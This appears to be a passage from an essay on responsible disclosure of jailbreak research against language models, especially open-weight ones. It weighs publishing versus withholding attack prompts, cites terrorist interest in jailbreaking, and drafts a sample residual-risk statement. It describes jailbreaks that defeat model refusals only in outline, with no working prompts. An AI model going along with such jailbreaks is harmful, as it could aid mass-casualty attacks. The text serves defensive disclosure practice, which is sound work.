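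For the open-weight models, the four criteria clearly favor withholding the artifacts permanently, because nobody can repair the copies that people already have. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to publish the idea. Publication would let hosting companies add filters and let developers train the next version to resist, but it would also teach the attack to people who can run a model but can't retrain it to stop refusing. The right choice depends on how many more fraudsters would use the idea and how many hosting companies would add a filter because of the paper, and the researcher knows neither number. Novelty isn't among the four criteria, but it may decide the matter, because publishing an idea that is already in the literature adds much less risk.

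The mass-harm case depends most on the rule about worst realistic harm. If 1,000 people tried the attack and 999 of them failed in the laboratory, the typical harm would be close to nothing, but under the rule the researcher has to consider what the remaining person could do. Motivated users do exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. On this view, the researcher should privately tell both the companies that host the models and a government body that can assess the danger, and should publish neither the prompts nor the mechanism. A filter on the hosted models wouldn't change this, because the downloadable ones would stay vulnerable.

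Two careful people could still disagree about what "realistic" means. One might point to the long record of failed biological weapons and argue that the attack removes a minor obstacle, and that mass harm isn't realistic for anyone who would need a chatbot's help. The other might answer that those failures involved older tools, and that a wrong guess can't be undone. They might also disagree about disclosing that the weakness exists. An announcement could press developers to act and warn governments the researcher doesn't know how to reach, but a determined group would also learn from it that the effort is worthwhile. For this kind of hazard, MLCommons discloses slightly more than the existence of a weakness. Its report gives the average rate of unsafe answers but not the models or methods behind it.

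### What an honest residual-risk statement contains

Papers often say that the authors withheld sensitive details "for safety reasons" without explaining what that achieved. A useful statement would list each artifact as released or withheld, because readers can't judge how much protection comes from withholding the prompts unless they know whether the program that generated them was released. It would also say whether anyone can get the withheld material on request, and it would commit the authors' later papers to the same limits unless they announce a change.

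The disclosure statement should also say who could rebuild the attack and how long it would take. Authors can test this before they publish by giving the draft, without the artifacts, to a few trusted people and an AI agent, and timing their attempts on one model. If the agent succeeds in half an hour, the authors know that withholding the prompts will achieve very little. Failed attempts are less conclusive. If five testers all fail, the true success rate among similar readers could still be as high as about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05). The statement should therefore give the number of testers and their skills as well as the result.

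When authors describe repairs, they should separate current hosted models from copies that people have downloaded, and say whether a repair blocked only their own examples or new ones as well. When they list who they warned, they should include dates and replies, and name any company that didn't answer or that they couldn't reach. If a non-disclosure agreement prevents them from publishing some of this, they can at least say that the agreement exists.

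For the open-weight case, such a statement might read:

We withhold our 40 prompts, the program that generated them and the results for individual models, and do not plan to release them. The idea is in the abstract, and we found no earlier description of it. Three of five programmers who read only this paper built a working version in an afternoon, so withholding the prompts will not stop a determined reader. A filter we sent to four hosting companies blocks most of our examples and about half of the new ones we tried. Copies of the models that people have already downloaded will remain vulnerable. We wrote to all six developers on 3 March. Four replied, and two have retrained their current versions.

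A reviewer could use the details in this statement to challenge the decision. Given three successes out of five, the reviewer might reasonably ask the authors to remove the mechanism from the paper as well.
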